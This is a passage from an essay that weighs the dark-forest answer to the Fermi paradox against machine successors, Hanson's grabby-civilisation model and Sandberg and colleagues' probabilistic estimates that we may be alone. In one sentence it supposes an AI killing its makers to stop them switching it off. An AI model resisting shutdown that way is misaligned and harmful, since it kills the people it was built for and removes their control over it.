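The surviving machines might not want to expand. In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American, 2024), Rees and Livio argue that we expect aliens to be aggressive because natural selection shaped us. Machines would develop without natural selection, so they "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". They might spend a billion years in quiet thought, perhaps in deep space, since they would need neither air nor liquid water.

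This is a reasonable objection to the assumption that every superintelligence is a hunter. But Rees and Livio also conclude that we won't be able to understand such machines' motives. If so, we can't assume they are peaceful either.

The Earth scientist Craig Walton replies in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that machines can't escape natural selection once they start to spread. Evolution needs only variation, inheritance and some variants being copied more than others. Machines that copied themselves around different stars would have to use different materials and sources of energy, and the delay in signals between stars would stop them from keeping all the copies the same. The versions that spread best would become the most common. Hanson and colleagues make a similar point about life on Earth, where species and cultures have repeatedly expanded into new territory, whatever their members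 wanted.

Walton's argument shows what happens once machines begin to spread, but it doesn't show that they must. A machine that stays at home and never copies itself is not under the pressure he describes. A reader of Walton's article suggested that settling space is so difficult that it might be a Great Filter even for AI. Walton replied that he is no longer afraid of a machine if it can't settle space.

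Walton also thinks it contrived to suppose that an AI would kill its makers and then never expand. A single case isn't so strange, since an AI might kill only to stop people from switching it off and want nothing further, but it does seem contrived to suppose that this happens on every planet.

Gale and colleagues suggest another way for machines to go unnoticed. Computers might prefer cold, dry places with little electrical noise, so they could live in space instead of on planets and communicate by methods we can't detect. The method they propose, quantum entanglement, wouldn't work, but the rest of their suggestion doesn't depend on it.

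Naudé also credits them with the idea that superintelligences may not see one another as threats, but their letter doesn't contain it. De Visscher makes a similar claim. He expects an AI to regard biological life as neither a threat nor a resource. If two AIs met, he expects they would merge, because each would gain the other's intelligence. In his view, they would be quiet because detectable signals waste energy, not out of fear.

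De Visscher reasons from three goals that he expects such an AI to have: protecting its makers, preserving itself and becoming more intelligent. He also expects biological species to be too scarce to compete seriously for resources. But by the dark-forest argument, an AI that wants to preserve itself has reason to be afraid. A biological species that is harmless today may build a rival AI before the next message arrives. Merging also requires each machine to accept code from an unfamiliar machine, which is how Naudé's "killer code" would work. Still, nobody has shown that fear is more likely than curiosity. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that cooperative civilisations would come to dominate, because allies can defend one another.

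### If even one expands

These possibilities could all be true of most machines and still not explain the silence, because if singularities are common, a single successor that expands is enough to change what we see. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, report that most estimates of the time needed to settle the galaxy are around ten million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. They also cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. According to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), no search has produced a definite detection.

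Hanson and colleagues model a universe in which some civilisations expand, and they call these civilisations *grabby*. A grabby civilisation spreads at a constant speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and stops only when it meets another. The model has three unknowns: how fast grabby civilisations spread, how often they appear, and how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time.

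In Carter's hard-steps model, a planet's chance of completing n hard steps rises as the nth power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that is habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to succeed. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them two thousand times longer. If their planets are suitable for life, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% would appear after ours, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

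Humans therefore look surprisingly early. The model's explanation is that if grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, a new civilisation can appear in empty space only before they arrive. Hanson and colleagues then treat our own date as typical of when grabby civilisations begin, and use it to estimate how often such civilisations appear.

Some researchers estimate how fast alien civilisations expand from the fact that we see none. Light from an expanding civilisation reaches us before its ships do, and we could see it coming during the gap. If it starts a billion light years away and we ignore the expansion of the universe, the gap is nine billion years at a tenth of the speed of light, one billion at half, and about 110 million at nine-tenths. Slow civilisations would be visible for so long that we should see some. Fast ones are hard to see before they arrive, because they would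 already have reached most of the places from which they could be seen, and we wouldn't exist there.

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Speed of expansion | More than half the speed of light |
| Share of the universe they control now | 40–50% |
| Galaxies each will eventually control | 100,000 to 30 million |
| Time until we could meet one | 200 million to 2 billion years |

Unlike Liu's hunters, these civilisations are conspicuous and rare, and the nearest is probably many millions of light years away. The model also counts against there being many quiet civilisations in our own galaxy. If grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones, there can be only so many quiet civilisations for each grabby one. With six hard steps, that ratio must exceed ten thousand before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way. For one to be active there now, the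 ratio must exceed ten million, if quiet civilisations last a million years.

Naudé's figure of 36 civilisations in the galaxy would require more than 360 million quiet civilisations for every expanding one. Even if quiet civilisations never died, the ratio would have to exceed about 360,000 to one. A defender of the dark forest would have to explain why fewer than one civilisation in 360,000 ever starts to expand and survives.

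The model's main weakness is that its argument for a deadline is only as strong as the case that humans are early. Most of the stars that outlast the Sun are small and dim, and their planets may suffer from violent flares or lose their atmospheres. If only planets of stars like the Sun can produce civilisations, humans are in roughly the earliest tenth of them, which hardly needs a special explanation. Hanson and colleagues object that this assumes life can arise only in conditions like ours. They may be right, but nobody knows whether life can arise in other conditions.

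### A forest that may be empty

There may be no other civilisations, in which case we don't need the dark forest to explain why we see none. Sandberg and colleagues think the Fermi paradox comes from treating guesses as measurements.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an imaginary calculation in which nine factors multiply together to give the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If a researcher uses the average, 0.1, for all nine, the chance per star is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none is then about 4 in 10⁴⁴, which makes an empty galaxy look impossible. But if the researcher lets each factor vary over its whole range, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because a few low factors are enough to make civilisations very rare, and low factors aren't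 unlikely.

Sandberg and colleagues did the same with the Drake equation. They first recombined other researchers' published estimates, then used their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. Finally, they worked out how much different kinds of failure to detect other civilisations should change the answer.

| What the calculation includes | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
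|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own estimates of the uncertainty | 52% | 38% |
| The same, with no signals from 1,000 nearby stars | 53% | 39% |
| The same, with no galaxy-wide civilisations in the survey | 66% | 54% |
| The same, with no sign that anyone has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The absence of alien settlers changes the result a great deal, because even one expanding civilisation could have reached us long ago, while listening for signals from other stars barely changes it because we have listened to so few.

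The figures for the galaxy are more reliable than those for the universe. Sandberg and colleagues used a range for how easily life begins that spans hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the chance of an empty universe comes almost entirely from the lowest part of that range. De Visscher considered such a wide range impractical and used a narrower one. The galaxy was still empty in 36% of his runs, but the observable universe was empty in only 0.13%. His galaxy result isn't independent confirmation, because he chose his range to match the results Sandberg and colleagues got from published estimates. But the chance of an empty galaxy remains large even after a big change in the assumptions.

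The same calculation weakens Garrett's case for a filter ahead of us. A silent sky should mostly change our estimates of the factors we know least about. In the most extreme case, silence lowers Sandberg and colleagues' median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of about 10³⁷, but it never lowers their median estimate of how long civilisations last by much more than half.

They also point out that an explanation based on hiding works only if hiding almost never fails. Suppose civilisations decide independently whether to hide. For an even chance that all of Naudé's 36 civilisations stay hidden, each needs a 98% chance of staying hidden. In a galaxy with a million civilisations, each one's chance of giving itself away can be no more than about one in 1.4 million.

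### What a defender can answer

A defender can reply that in Liu's forest, the civilisations that fail to hide are destroyed, so the survivors are quiet whatever they would have preferred. This answers the calculation above well, because a single cause then explains every case of silence.

The hunters would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a civilisation begins to expand at half the speed of light, and a hunter 200 light years away fires as soon as it notices. Even a weapon travelling at almost the speed of light would arrive about 400 years after the expansion began. By then the civilisation would have spread over a region 200 light years in radius, which in our part of the galaxy contains more than 100,000 stars. If the hunter were ten light years away, the region would contain fewer than twenty. To stop every expansion in time, hunters would need weapons close to almost every star,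 so they would need to have spread through the galaxy themselves without leaving any sign that we can see.

Ivliev argues in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) that machine industry could spread through small probes and modest use of local resources instead of capturing the light of whole galaxies. An empty-looking sky would then rule out only conspicuous expansion. Hanson and colleagues also allow that grabby civilisations might change their regions only subtly. In that case, we couldn't infer how fast they expand from their apparent absence, but astronomers might look for faint circular borders in the sky.

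This is probably the best reply, and it also helps anyone who thinks the machines are peaceful. Quiet machines might be hiding, saving energy or doing very little. If they have spread as far as the solar system, Korhonen's objection applies to them too, since they have left life on Earth alone.

A defender can also ask how sure we are that we would notice other civilisations. Let h be the chance that we would see nothing even if the galaxy contained others. Starting from Sandberg and colleagues' 52% chance that we are alone in it, Bayes's rule gives a new chance of:

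0.52 / (0.52 + 0.48h)

| Chance that other civilisations would be invisible to us (h) | Chance we are alone in the galaxy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 55% |

Doubts about whether our searches could detect other civilisations affect how likely we should think it is that they exist. Someone who thinks they have an even chance of being invisible to us should put the chance that there are any in the galaxy at about one in three, which is high enough to take seriously.

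Silence can't lower the chance that we are alone below the initial 52%, even if hiding always works. An empty galaxy is certain to be silent, so silence can't be evidence for hidden civilisations over no civilisations. Anyone who believes in the dark forest needs another reason to think that the hunters exist.

One possible reason would be an object somebody left behind. Ivliev cites Davies and Wagner's suggestion to search existing images of the Moon for alien technology. Gale and colleagues mention a 1980 photographic search for probes parked near Earth and the Moon. It found none, but it could easily have missed a small, inactive one.
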